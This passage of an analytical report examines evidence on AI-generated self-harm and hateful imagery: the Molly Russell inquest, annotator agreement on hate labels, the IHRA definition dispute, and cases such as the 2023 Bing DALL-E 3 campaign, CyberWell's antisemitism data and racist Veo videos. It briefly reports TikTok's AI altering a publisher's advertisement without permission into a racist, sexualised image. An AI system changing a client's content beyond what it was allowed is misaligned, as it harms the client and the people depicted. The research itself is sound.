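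Material found to be protective usually includes a story or an offer of help, while a generated picture that presents death as peaceful has neither. But image generators can also illustrate stories about getting through a crisis, so a filter that blocks every picture related to suicide would block some that might help.

### The Molly Russell inquest

The best-known finding that online content contributed to a death comes from the inquest into the 2017 death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London. In September 2022 the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that self-harm had caused her death, and that both depression and the content she had seen online had been affecting her at the time. He found that this content had contributed to her death in a "more than minimal way", according to *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) by Leigh Day, the law firm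 that represented her family.

The coroner's description of the content is close to the definition of glorification. According to SWGfL (2022), a British online-safety charity, he said that some of it was particularly graphic and tended to portray self-harm and suicide as the inevitable result of a condition that no one could recover from. He also said the sites had normalised Molly Russell's depression without any "counterbalance of normality". In October he sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Molly Russell*, 2022). His main recommendation to the government was to consider an independent regulator and new laws to protect children online, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022).

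An inquest can examine one person's life and online history far more closely than a survey can, and this one strongly supports the claim that such material can contribute to a death. It can't show how often that happens. "More than minimal" is a threshold, so the contribution could have been modest or very large. The inquest also had no comparison group. Many other depressed teenagers saw similar posts and survived, and some teenagers die by suicide without seeing any. To estimate a general effect, researchers would need to know how many people fall into each of those groups, and they would still have to deal with the selection problem described above.

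The inquest also provides no direct evidence about AI-generated images, because Molly died about five years before image generators reached the public.

### Do generated images have the same effect?

None of the studies above tested AI-generated images separately. The data for both reviews and the 2018 Instagram survey predate publicly available image generators, and the newer surveys didn't ask whether the content people saw was AI-generated. The case for treating generated images like other images therefore depends on how images affect people.

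Some of the effects in the reviews seem to require only that the viewer sees the picture, while others depend on the viewer believing that a real person is behind it. The right-hand column of this table is inferred from those explanations, not from experiments.

| Effect reported for images made by people | Would a generated image have it? |
|---|---|
| A physical reaction, or memories of past self-harm | Probably, because it depends on what the picture shows |
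| Lower mood | Probably, for the same reason |
| Competing with someone else's injuries | Less likely if the viewer knows that nobody was injured |
| Believing that self-harm is common | Possible if viewers mistake the pictures for photographs |
| Feeling less alone | Less likely unless a real person shares the picture to express their own experience |

A realistic generated picture without a label could have all of these effects, since viewers would react to it as a photograph. An obviously artificial picture might provoke less competition, but it would also offer less of the comfort people get from knowing that someone else feels as they do. In the experiment with 97 young adults, brief accounts were enough to produce a short-term effect, which suggests that a photograph isn't necessary.

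The images in this research also differ from pictures that glorify suicide. Fourteen of the 15 studies in the review by Susi and colleagues dealt with graphic images of self-injury. The other was an experiment that included suicide-related images, and it measured how people rated them, not how they later behaved. In the interviews and questionnaires that Marchant and colleagues reviewed, people commonly described open wounds as more triggering than scars. A beautiful picture of a death may contain no wound. It could be less harmful because it is less shocking, or more harmful because it makes death appealing, and the existing studies can't settle which. Susi and colleagues also excluded fictional portrayals such as television dramas, which would have been a useful comparison for pictures that viewers know are invented.

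People can also use a generator to make pictures about themselves. The nearest evidence is a study, included in both reviews, that interviewed 17 people who made drawings, poems, videos and other work about self-harm by hand. Some said making it gave them an outlet for distress and reduced their urges to self-harm. Typing a request takes much less time and effort than drawing, so a generator may not provide the same distraction or sense of expression.

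Marchant and colleagues note that people with suicidal thoughts often have detailed mental images of a future suicidal act, and that most young people who self-injure have mental images of it when the urge is strong. An image generator could make these frightening thoughts more vivid by turning them into realistic pictures of the user. Clinicians have raised a similar concern about personalised pictures of thin bodies. But a picture of a frightening thought might also help someone discuss it with a therapist, so it is unclear whether the effect would be harmful or helpful.

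### Do generators add exposure?

A generated picture adds to exposure only if the person who sees it would otherwise have seen nothing similar. If it replaces a similar photograph in a teenager's feed, the teenager sees the same number of harmful pictures. Self-harm content was already plentiful online before generators existed. In a study covered by Marchant and colleagues, one hashtag used by people with mental illness, including people who self-harm, returned about 1.5 million results on Instagram. Since feeds are the most common route to self-harm content, what the recommendation system selects probably matters more than how many pictures are available.

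The case that generators increase exposure is stronger when people make pictures privately. A social network can remove a photograph and stop recommending similar ones, but a person with an open-weight model can keep making new pictures on their own computer. The most likely users are people who already search for such content. Only 7.5% of the exposed pupils in the English survey had searched for it, but the link with depression was strongest among those who had only searched. In 2023, members of an eating-disorder forum shared AI-generated pictures, which shows that some people use generators in this way but not that they saw more harmful pictures overall, because they may have looked at fewer photographs.

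There is some evidence that people rarely post explicit images of their own self-harm on the main social networks. *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* (Bye, Trevillion and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 images that 20 young mental health patients in London had posted within a week of self-harming. None showed self-harm or idealised it, but the sample was small and included no private messages or images from TikTok or Snapchat, where people may post differently. The researchers suggest that fear of stigma and better moderation may both help explain the absence of such images. If photographs of self-harm are becoming harder to find, generated images could replace them.

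Generators could also expose content moderators to more self-harm images. If a company sends uncertain cases to moderators, a picture that no user ever sees may still upset an employee. The reviews of self-harm images covered social media users, forum members and volunteers in experiments, so their results can't simply be applied to moderators. Moderators may see hundreds of such pictures without seeking them out, and unlike many people in those studies, they may have no history of self-harm.

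To find out whether image generators increase people's exposure to self-harm images, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record both the generated images and the photographs they see. A company's count of blocked requests would not be enough, because it leaves out what people looked at after a refusal.

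## What counts as a hateful depiction of a group

A hateful depiction needs a target, a message and something that carries the message. The target is a group that shares a protected trait, such as ethnicity or religion. The message degrades or threatens the group or incites hostility toward it. The carrier can be a symbol, a caricature, a scene or text inside the picture.

Suppose an image generator draws people in the traditional dress of a religious minority as rats coming out of a sewer. The clothing identifies the group, and the rats' bodies and the sewer portray its members as vermin. Without the clothing, the image would show only rats, and if the same people had human bodies and were walking out of a railway station, it would not degrade them.

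### Stereotypes, offence, satire and propaganda

A stereotype attributes a trait to a whole group. Many are trivial, such as the Frenchman with a beret and a baguette, and a picture of one becomes hateful only if the trait is degrading or threatening. In practice, researchers struggle to separate stereotypes from hate. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos had annotators rate the same pictures for both, and 34.1% of the pictures made from stereotype prompts counted as at least mildly hateful. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, merged hate and stereotypes into one category because they overlapped so much.

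An image can be offensive without targeting a group. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) describes two AI-generated images from 4chan, an anonymous forum. One shows the cartoon character SpongeBob flying a plane into the World Trade Center, which is cruel to the victims' families but doesn't attack anyone for a protected trait. The other shows Mickey Mouse as a concentration camp guard. It doesn't caricature Jewish people, but it turns the murder of Jews into a joke, which many viewers would reasonably see as degrading the victims.

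Political satire ridicules people for what they do or believe. A cartoon of a prime minister as a greedy pig is harsh but ordinary. If the prime minister is Jewish or Muslim, the same cartoon may insult the politician's religion, because Judaism and Islam both regard pigs as unclean.

Extremist propaganda can promote a movement without showing its enemies. A heroic portrait of a Nazi soldier shows no target, though anyone who knows the ideology can infer one. Giakoumoglou and colleagues let annotators rate a picture as extreme hate speech if it was associated with extremist ideology beyond reasonable doubt, so their category includes more than pictures that degrade a particular group.

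Unequal representation is a separate problem from hateful depiction. A generator that draws nearly every surgeon as a white man has a bias worth fixing, but that bias doesn't make any of the pictures hateful.

### Pictures whose meaning depends on context

A swastika in a history lesson usually documents hatred without promoting it. The Jerusalem Post's *IHRA antisemitism definition co-author on its origins, purpose* includes a photograph of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, looking at a Jewish grave defaced with a swastika. The photograph is journalism about a hateful act. Giakoumoglou and colleagues told their annotators to distinguish between documenting hatred and promoting it. That distinction is harder to apply to a generated picture of a Nazi rally, which documents no real event. A teacher could use the picture in a lesson and an admirer of the Nazis could use it as decoration,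 so the words around it matter a great deal.

A swastika on the door of a Hindu temple is a sign of good fortune, as it was for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains long before the Nazis existed. A picture of that door has no target group and no degrading message. The Nazi version often stands on one corner and the Hindu version often has dots between its arms, but neither rule is reliable, and an image generator may draw the details wrong. Surroundings such as a temple, flowers or worshippers are better evidence of which meaning is intended. A filter that blocks every swastika would stop Hindus from using the generator to illustrate their own festivals.

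A caricature can be hateful without any forbidden symbol. *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021), a definition written by a group of scholars, notes that antisemitic caricatures often show Jews as grotesque, with big noses and signs of wealth. A filter that detects only forbidden symbols would miss such an image. None of these elements is hateful alone, so a filter that blocked large noses would also block portraits of real people.

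A picture of a rally with national flags is even harder to judge. Annotators in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues disagreed about a generated picture of a rally with UK flags. People wave the same flags at royal weddings, football celebrations and marches against immigrants, so the annotators had to guess whether the scene implied that some group should be excluded. If the image had been a photograph of a real rally, they could have looked up who organised it and what the speakers said.

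The caption can also supply the entire hateful message. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin and asked people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China to judge the memes in their own language. One caption was a joke about arriving in Cologne just in time for New Year. Germany was the only country where a majority called the meme hate speech. New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument about refugees. German viewers probably took the caption as an accusation against the people in the picture, while viewers elsewhere saw a holiday joke.

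In that case the caption was at least part of the image. When the hateful words are in the surrounding post, an annotator who sees only the image can't identify the hate. Most research datasets have this problem because they treat memes as isolated images, according to *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026).

### Coded hate

Coded hate often refers to a group without naming it. *The Jerusalem Declaration* gives the example of claims that the Rothschild banking family controls the world, which imply the same about Jews. Codes let people address those who share their views while telling everyone else they meant no harm.

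The simplest filter is a keyword list, which blocks a prompt or post if it contains a listed word. *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* explains that people once sorted text with similar hand-written rules, whereas modern systems mostly use machine learning. A list can catch a slur, but the Cologne caption contains no word that anyone would list. Adding "Rothschild" would block biographies and articles about banking. Each language also needs its own list. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a collection of 5,000 hand-labelled Arabic memes, exists partly because earlier collections were mostly in English and because hateful meaning in Arabic memes comes from picture, text and cultural context together.

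Some hateful images contain no words to match. In 2023 Cauberghs found generated pictures on 4chan with antisemitic caricatures and Nazi symbols hidden inside innocent-looking scenes. Viewers often don't notice the hidden figure at first, but they can't miss it once they have seen it. People also see patterns that nobody put there, such as faces in clouds, so a moderator has to decide whether a shape is deliberate or a coincidence.

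Coded hateful posts seem to escape moderation more often than openly hateful ones. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) examined 307 AI-generated posts, many of them videos, that the monitoring group had judged antisemitic. Those still online typically relied on coded language, mockery or disclaimers such as a satire tag. CyberWell finds posts using antisemitic keywords, and analysts then review each one. A wordless picture with an ordinary description might never reach the analysts, so the collection probably underrepresents the most heavily coded material.

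### The dispute over the IHRA definition

People who label pictures need a written definition, and the most widely adopted definition of antisemitism is strongly disputed. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted it in 2016 as a "working definition" without legal force. IHRA (2016) describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and says that it can take visual forms. That description is vague, so most of the practical guidance comes from the 11 examples that follow. They include calls to kill Jews, myths about Jewish power and Holocaust denial, and seven of them mention Israel.

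Michael Whine, one of the definition's authors, told The Jerusalem Post that when a European monitoring body asked Jewish communities about antisemitism in 2003 and 2004, it found they had no common understanding of what the word now covered. Respondents knew that a slogan calling for Israel's death was antisemitic if someone painted it on a synagogue, but they weren't sure about the same slogan on a wall around the corner. The definition gave them a shared way to record incidents, and 48 countries have since adopted or endorsed it. The European Commission's *Definition of antisemitism* says that its examples match what the vast majority of Jewish Europeans in an EU survey considered antisemitic. That is a good reason to take the examples seriously, since members of a target group often recognise a code that others miss.

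Critics object mainly to the examples about Israel. *The IHRA Working Definition of Anti-Semitism*, by IMEU, an American group that provides information about Palestinians, argues that the definition conflates criticism of Israel with antisemitism and threatens free speech. *The Jerusalem Declaration*, which now has more than 400 signatories, calls the IHRA text unclear and instead defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". Kenneth Stern, often described as the IHRA definition's main author, has accused right-wing Jews of "weaponizing" it.

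Defenders reply that the text already protects political speech. It says criticism of Israel "similar to that leveled against any other country" can't be regarded as antisemitic, and that the examples apply only after considering the overall context. NGO Monitor's opinion piece *The Jerusalem Declaration’s Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism* says activists, especially supporters of boycotting Israel, distort the examples when they call them an attempt to silence criticism.

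The table applies both texts to six invented pictures.

| Picture | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| A grotesque Jewish banker holding the globe | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| An Israeli leader drawn using the medieval myth that Jews murder Christian children | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| An Israeli leader in Nazi uniform | Matches an example, subject to context | Not mentioned, so context decides |
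| A poster accusing Israel of apartheid | Could match an example or count as ordinary criticism | Not antisemitic in itself |
| A poster calling for a boycott of Israel | Not mentioned, but could count as a double standard | Not antisemitic in itself |
| A map of one shared state with equal rights for everyone | Could count as denying Jewish self-determination | Not antisemitic |

The two definitions give the same result for the caricature and the medieval myth, and differ mostly on political posters. Both also leave a good deal to judgement. Cauberghs describes a generated picture of a city under bombardment in which the explosions form a Star of David, and takes it to imply that all Jews support the bombing of Gaza. If so, the picture is antisemitic under both definitions, because each includes holding Jews collectively responsible for Israel's actions. But the star is also on Israel's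 flag, so someone could read the picture as accusing only the state.

The defenders' point about context is fair, but it helps less with pictures. An annotator who sees a poster without its author, date or accompanying post has little context to consider and may just match it to the nearest example. Software developers can then use these labels. IHRA has promoted, as a way to help automated systems flag antisemitic content, a collection of tweets that researchers labelled using its definition.

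CyberWell labels posts this way too. It put 75.6% of its 307 posts under the example about stereotypes and conspiracies, which would also be antisemitic under the Jerusalem Declaration, so the choice of definition probably matters less for that collection than one would expect from the political argument. CyberWell also added two categories that neither text requires, one for denying attacks on Jews or Israelis and another for claims that Jews staged attacks on themselves. In *The Evolution of Online Antisemitism*, it filed denial of Hamas's massacre of 7 October 2023 under the example about calling for or justifying violence, while admitting that the definition might not entirely fit. Denying a massacre isn't the same as calling for another one, so readers need to know about this choice when they interpret the report's figures for violent antisemitism.

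The IHRA definition of antisemitism is still politically disputed. In October 2026, Australia's antisemitism envoy proposed embedding it in government, schools and universities, and the Jewish Council of Australia called this a threat to free speech (National Secular Lobby, *What is the IHRA antisemitism definition, and why is it contested?*, 2026). In November, Italy's parliament voted to write the definition into national law. The same month, Jewish students withdrew a motion against antisemitism at the European Youth Forum after delegates tried to separate the definition from the rest of the motion (Cregor, *European Youth Forum rejects call for tougher action on antisemitism*, 2026).

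### How far people agree

Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked eight annotators, all of Greek cultural background, to rate 1,500 generated pictures. Each picture received at least four votes in each category, on a scale of no, mild, moderate and extreme. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

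kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for violence and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for stereotypes. People can see blood in an image, but to recognise hate they often have to know what a symbol means and guess why it is there.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two annotators give pictures yes-or-no labels and each calls 20% of them hateful. If they labelled at random at that rate, they would both say yes 4% of the time and both say no 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 87.5% of the pictures, kappa is (0.875 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.61. Most of this agreement is on pictures that both label as not hateful. When one annotator calls a picture hateful, the other agrees only about 69% of the time. If kappa were 0.80 and each still called 20% of pictures hateful, this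 would rise to 84%.

The researchers then averaged the votes to give each picture one label. If the four ratings, from harmless to extreme, are numbered 0 to 3, a picture that two people call harmless and two call extreme averages 1.5, halfway between mild and moderate, though nobody chose either of those ratings. Averaging makes a sharp disagreement look like agreement that the picture is slightly bad.

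The share of pictures counted as hateful depends on how mild ratings are treated. The main analysis counted pictures rated mild as unsafe, which made 46.0% of the pictures from hate prompts hateful. If mild counts as safe, the figure falls to 27.6%. For gore prompts, the same change only lowers the share of violent pictures from 89.2% to 85.2%. The instructions defined mild hate speech as a connection that "requires interpretation", including coded symbols that aren't immediately obvious. Counting mild ratings as unsafe therefore includes coded hate but may also include ambiguous flags, while counting them as safe excludes both.

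Annotators with similar backgrounds can agree because they all miss the same thing. If none of the eight annotators recognised an insult aimed at a caste in India or a symbol from an American forum, they would all rate the picture harmless and kappa would go up. The researchers acknowledge that the panel was homogeneous and that background affects judgements of hate. They argue that explicit content is clear enough for such a panel to label reliably, which is convincing for gore but much less so for hate.

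Differences between countries suggest how much a different panel might change the labels. In a study by Bui and colleagues, each country's label for a meme was the majority judgment of at least five people. Two countries' labels matched on 74% of the memes on average, and those of the United States and India on only 67%. Random labelling would have produced matches on about half, since a little over half of the memes were hateful by most countries' labels. All five countries' labels matched on 44%.

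Culture doesn't account for most of this disagreement, though. Two groups drawn at random from all five countries agreed on 79% of the memes, so national differences lowered agreement by about 5 percentage points on average, and by 12 for the United States and India. Much of the rest comes from individuals who read the same meme differently. Seven people with ties to both the United States and India explained why those two countries' labels differed. About 85% of their reasons concerned matters such as social norms, history and sensitivity about minorities, and only 5% were language errors.

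Rastogi and colleagues recruited a much more varied panel of 637 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 generated pictures together with their prompts. Agreement was just 0.24 on a similar scale. The researchers had deliberately chosen pictures that earlier raters disagreed about, whereas the 1,500 pictures in the Greek study included many from ordinary news captions, so the low figure doesn't mean that diverse panels are unworkable. In simulated panels of five, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 pictures, out of 450 in the bias category, that everyone else would probably have passed. The composition of a panel therefore changes only about 6% of these labels, but they may well belong to the pictures that matter most to the people they show.

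### What "ground truth" means for hate

Researchers test a classifier against labels they call the "ground truth". For hateful pictures, these labels record one panel's decisions under a particular definition and cut-off. The labels are still useful, because a kappa of 0.61 indicates agreement far above chance, and people can recognise that a picture showing a minority as rats is hateful without a perfect definition. But a precise score against such labels can give a false impression of certainty. A generator's measured rate of unsafe output could change if another panel rated the same pictures.

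Disagreement between annotators also makes a high classifier score harder to interpret. In the invented example, a second person confirmed 69% of the first person's hateful labels. A classifier with 70% recall against those labels would do about as well as the second person. A classifier with 95% recall might be very good at recognising hate, or it might have learned the first annotator's habits, including the mistakes. Testing it on labels from a different panel would help show which.

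Publishing every vote, along with the annotators' backgrounds and exact instructions, would let others recalculate the results with a different cut-off or examine the disputed pictures separately. Rastogi and colleagues released their raters' individual responses. Giakoumoglou and colleagues kept their pictures private because the collection could be misused, though vetted researchers may be given access. That is sensible with hateful material, but it means few people from the groups depicted will be able to check the labels.

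## How generated hate spreads and whom it harms

### The 2023 Bing campaign

In early October 2023, Microsoft gave all users of its Bing search engine free access to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's new image generator. Within days, people on 4chan were using it to make racist and antisemitic pictures. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, which broke the story, described a thread in which users were asked to make pictures, add captions and spread them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The reporters also saw some of the pictures on a TikTok account.

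*The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), by Bellingcat, a group that investigates material posted publicly online, describes realistic pictures the users made of Orthodox Jewish men preparing to eat a baby, carrying out the 9/11 attacks and bringing migrants across the US border. One user made a convincing poster, with the Pixar logo, for an invented Pixar film that made a joke of the Holocaust. Bellingcat also tried similar requests on three other generators. Bing's generator followed complicated instructions better than those three and produced more Nazi symbols.

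The size of the campaign is uncertain. Bellingcat counted 254 posts on 4chan's politics board in the first days of October that mentioned the web address of Bing's generator. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, later found hundreds of posts sharing the link, with more than 100,000 replies in total. Many replies included a picture that looked AI-generated. These counts don't measure how many pictures the campaign produced, because someone could make 50 without posting the link, and a reply could contain only text. They also don't measure how many pictures left 4chan or how many people saw them elsewhere.

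Microsoft told reporters that it was investigating and was adding guardrails and filters. In November it announced a partnership with Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against extremist use of the internet. Media Matters found 4chan users still making such pictures despite the companies' promises. OpenAI told Bellingcat that Microsoft ran its own safety measures for DALL-E 3. When one company supplies the model and another runs the service, outsiders have a harder time telling which should have stopped a picture.

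*The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) is a small study of images shared by the same 4chan community the following year. It collected 900 images from April to July 2024 and identified 66 different AI-generated ones. Nineteen were racist, 19 were antisemitic and six used Nazi imagery, with some images in more than one group. Most of the 900 came from a Twitter account that republished 4chan material, so they partly reflect what that account selected. The study also relied on software to detect AI-generated images, which may have missed many. It shows that the practice continued after the Bing campaign, but not how common it was.

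### CyberWell's 307 posts

In May 2026, CyberWell published the most detailed collection of generated hate on mainstream social networks. Its analysts verified 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. The posts had 30,345,631 views and more than 2.8 million likes, shares and comments. The view count excludes still pictures on Facebook and Instagram, and it may count the same person more than once.

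A third of the posts (33.2%) showed Jews as greedy or obsessed with money. Holocaust-related hate, mostly mockery, appeared in 21.5%, and 21.2% celebrated or justified violence against Jews in response to an event such as an attack or a war. The Pixar joke from 2023 continued, now as videos. One trailer for an invented film showed Hitler as a playful cartoon character and had more than 66,500 views on TikTok.

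Some of this evidence is about audio rather than images. A "significant share" of the collection used one AI-generated song that celebrated deaths in Israel during its war with Iran in June 2025. One person made the song, and others reposted it across all the major platforms. In at least one YouTube video, it played over images of real destruction.

The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts, but removal rates differed greatly between platforms. The post counts in this table are calculated from CyberWell's percentages.

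| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |

CyberWell suggests that TikTok and Meta did better because their rules on AI-generated content are more explicit. That may be true, but the mix of posts also differed between platforms. Across all platforms, moderators removed 87.3% of the posts that glorified, justified or called for violence, compared with about 52% of the rest. A platform with a larger share of violent posts would therefore have a higher removal rate even if its moderators were no stricter. The gap between YouTube and X could also be due to chance, since the figure for X is based on only 25 posts.

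These rates probably overstate how often platforms moderate an ordinary hateful post. In a press release, CyberWell (2026) says that the rates show how much of the content reported to the platforms was eventually moderated. CyberWell is also a "trusted flagger" for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, which means that its reports come through a recognised partnership. A report from an unknown user may not get the same attention.

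Posts that promoted violence got about as many views on average as the other posts in CyberWell's collection, but they drew a stronger response. They made up 33.2% of the collection and received 33.7% of the views and 41.4% of the likes, shares and comments. The press release also says that the most extreme material "spread the fastest and reached the widest audiences", but these figures don't support the claim about audiences.

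### What a collection of posts can't show

CyberWell found its posts by searching for them, so there is no total from which to calculate how common they are. If analysts find 307 generated antisemitic posts this way, the platforms might contain 400 or 400,000. To estimate that, researchers would need to draw a random sample from everything people posted or watched and count the hateful items in it.

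Searching also affects which kinds of posts the collection contains. CyberWell reports that 98.4% of its items date from June 2025 or later and describes this as a sharp rise. Much of the rise may be real, because in May Google had released Veo 3, a video generator that also produces speech. But June was also when CyberWell found the song about Israel and began flagging copies of it. Because the song is popular and about a war, it could also partly explain why CyberWell found that calls for violence, or justifications of it, were more than twice as common in this collection as in its collection of antisemitic posts from 2025.

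A removal rate has a different weakness because it ignores how quickly posts are removed. Suppose a video would get a million views if left up, 900,000 of them in its first four days. Removing it on the fifth day prevents at most 100,000 views, yet the video counts as removed just as it would if a moderator had caught it within the hour. CyberWell says that violent posts often stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of thousands or millions of views. A more useful measure would be the share of views that came before removal.

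Removing a video late still prevents further views, and closing the account takes away its owner's audience. But other people may already have copied the video. CyberWell found at least three TikTok accounts posting antisemitic videos with the same creator's watermark, and the videos kept circulating after platforms had acted against individual accounts. Platforms could use such watermarks to find copies.

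### Muslims in India

*AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, examines a larger collection of 1,326 anti-Muslim images and videos that 297 accounts posted on X, Instagram and Facebook between May 2023 and May 2025. The researchers chose accounts with large followings and a record of hateful posts, so the collection shows what committed propagandists do with image generators, not what an average Indian user sees. One of the people behind the report called it "only a microcosm" of what was happening, according to Nikkei Asia. That may well be true, but a sample chosen this way can't establish it.

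Some pictures showed Muslims as snakes wearing skullcaps. Others sexualised Muslim women or illustrated conspiracy theories, including one that Muslims were sabotaging the railways. In March 2025, when many people were turning their photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, these accounts used the same gentle style to depict violence against Muslims. Hindu nationalist news outlets also produced generated pictures and spread them well beyond the original accounts.

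The report's headline figure of 27.3 million "engagements" includes 24.5 million views, nearly all of them on X. The Instagram and Facebook totals count only likes, comments and shares, so they can't be compared with X's. Without views, the posts drew about 2.8 million reactions, and Instagram was well ahead of X. The 6.7 million "interactions" reported for sexualised pictures of Muslim women must also be mostly views, because the whole collection drew fewer than half that many reactions.

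The researchers reported 187 of the posts for breaking the platforms' rules, but the platforms had removed only one by the time the researchers published. That is far below CyberWell's 63.5% removal rate, although the two groups reported different posts by different routes and may have waited different lengths of time before checking. The difference still suggests that a high removal rate for one kind of hate, reported by one specialist organisation, is weak evidence of how well platforms protect other groups.

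### Racist videos and advertisements

In the summer of 2025, racist videos that appeared to come from the video generator Veo 3 spread on TikTok. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* describes several that show Black people as monkeys or criminals. In the most popular, with 14.2 million views, a white police officer spots a Black person and starts shooting. Other videos ridiculed Asian people, Jews and immigrants. Media Matters attributed the videos to Veo because of their labels and captions, and because no shot ran longer than Veo's eight-second limit. This is good evidence that many of the videos came from Veo, but it doesn't prove that each one did.

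The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) found 11 accounts that posted racist generated videos while advertising goods through TikTok's shopping service, which usually pays a commission of up to 20%. The videos it identified had almost 8.5 million views. Several showed soldiers or explosives attacking migrants in small boats, and one user who posted such a clip sold phone accessories and walkie-talkies. TikTok removed 23 videos after the journalists contacted it. Three of the accounts had made sales, according to TikTok, but they may have earned very little. TikTok also said it removes 99% of content that breaks its rules before anyone reports it, but that figure can only include violations the company knows about.

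Some larger figures are easy to misread. OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links to a Guardian article about anti-immigrant material "among" generated content with billions of views. That figure covers all of the generated content, not only the hateful material.

OpenAI's Sora app let users generate videos, watch each other's and change them with a new instruction. Swindle (2025), in *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App*, reports that someone took a harmless clip of a woman in a flat full of fizzy drinks and replaced her with a rabbi surrounded by coins. Another video about Jews and money had nearly 11,000 likes within three weeks of the app's launch, and many users made their own versions. OpenAI said it had teams watching for trends and adjusting its safeguards. It discontinued Sora in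 March 2026. CyberWell's press release attributes this to misuse, but its full report calls it part of a broader business decision.

In all these cases, people wanted the hateful result, or at least chose to post it, but an advertising dispute in early 2026 may be different. The games publisher Finji said that TikTok had used AI to alter one of its advertisements without permission. The altered picture gave a game's heroine exaggerated hips and a bikini bottom, according to Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads*. The character is a Black woman, and Kotaku notes that the changes fit a racist stereotype. TikTok first said that it could find no sign of AI-generated material, then that it was "no longer disputing whether this occurred". It blamed an advertising format that Finji had apparently joined without knowing. If Finji's account is right, nobody asked for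 a racist picture, and the public saw it before anyone at Finji did.

*AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) describes another advertisement, a generated YouTube video that included racist imagery and mocked people's accents. The video appeared to promote RiseGuide, a self-improvement app, but it isn't known who made it, and the app's owners may not have approved it. Google says that software and human reviewers check advertisements before they run.

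### What exposure to hate does to people

Millions of views don't prove that anyone was harmed. The best summary of the research on harm is *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 55 studies on people who came across hate online, in the traditional media or in political propaganda.

The review expresses effects as standardised differences, known as *d*. This is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

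d = (average of exposed group − average of unexposed group) / standard deviation

With a *d* of 0.4, and assuming a bell-shaped spread of scores, a random person from the exposed group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

**People in the targeted group.** The largest effect in the review is on symptoms of depression, with a *d* of 1.1, or about 78% in the same comparison. It comes from experiments, so existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it. But it combines only two results, and it is hard to reconcile with the review's finding of no clear effect on negative emotions about the hateful content. The link with lower life satisfaction is much smaller (0.19) and comes from surveys, in which unhappy people might notice or remember more hate. Hate can also affect people who were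 not attacked personally. Madriaza and colleagues cite research on "vicarious victimisation", in which people who share a victim's identity report more loneliness and depression.

**Other viewers.** In experiments, people who saw hateful material had more negative attitudes towards the group it attacked. The average effect was *d* = 0.41, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.82, so there is probably an effect, but its size is very uncertain. The effect on stereotypes was smaller, and its range includes zero. Hateful comments also led to more hateful comments. Exposure reduced trust between groups but did not increase support for political violence.

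The evidence for desensitisation is less direct. Madriaza and colleagues cite studies in which people who often saw online hate were less likely to intervene when they saw it again, and one of these studies suggests that frequent exposure weakens the emotional side of empathy. Their own analysis found that people exposed to hate did not show more shock or disgust. This could reflect desensitisation, or the participants may never have found the material very upsetting. To tell the difference, researchers would have to measure the same people's reactions as exposure increases.

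**Violence.** People who had seen more hate were more likely to report violent behaviour offline (*d* = 0.47). This figure comes from two correlations, and people already inclined to violence may look for hateful material. Surveys of self-harm images have the same problem. The review found no direct effect on hate crimes in particular areas, but attacks are rare, and an effect on a few people would be hard to detect in local crime figures.

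The 2024 riots in Britain are the clearest documented case of generated images circulating during mass violence. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, false rumours spread that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined two pictures that were probably AI-generated and appeared on Facebook in the days after the murders. One showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler in front of Parliament. The other showed a giant white man chasing Muslim men, and included a time and place to gather in Newcastle.

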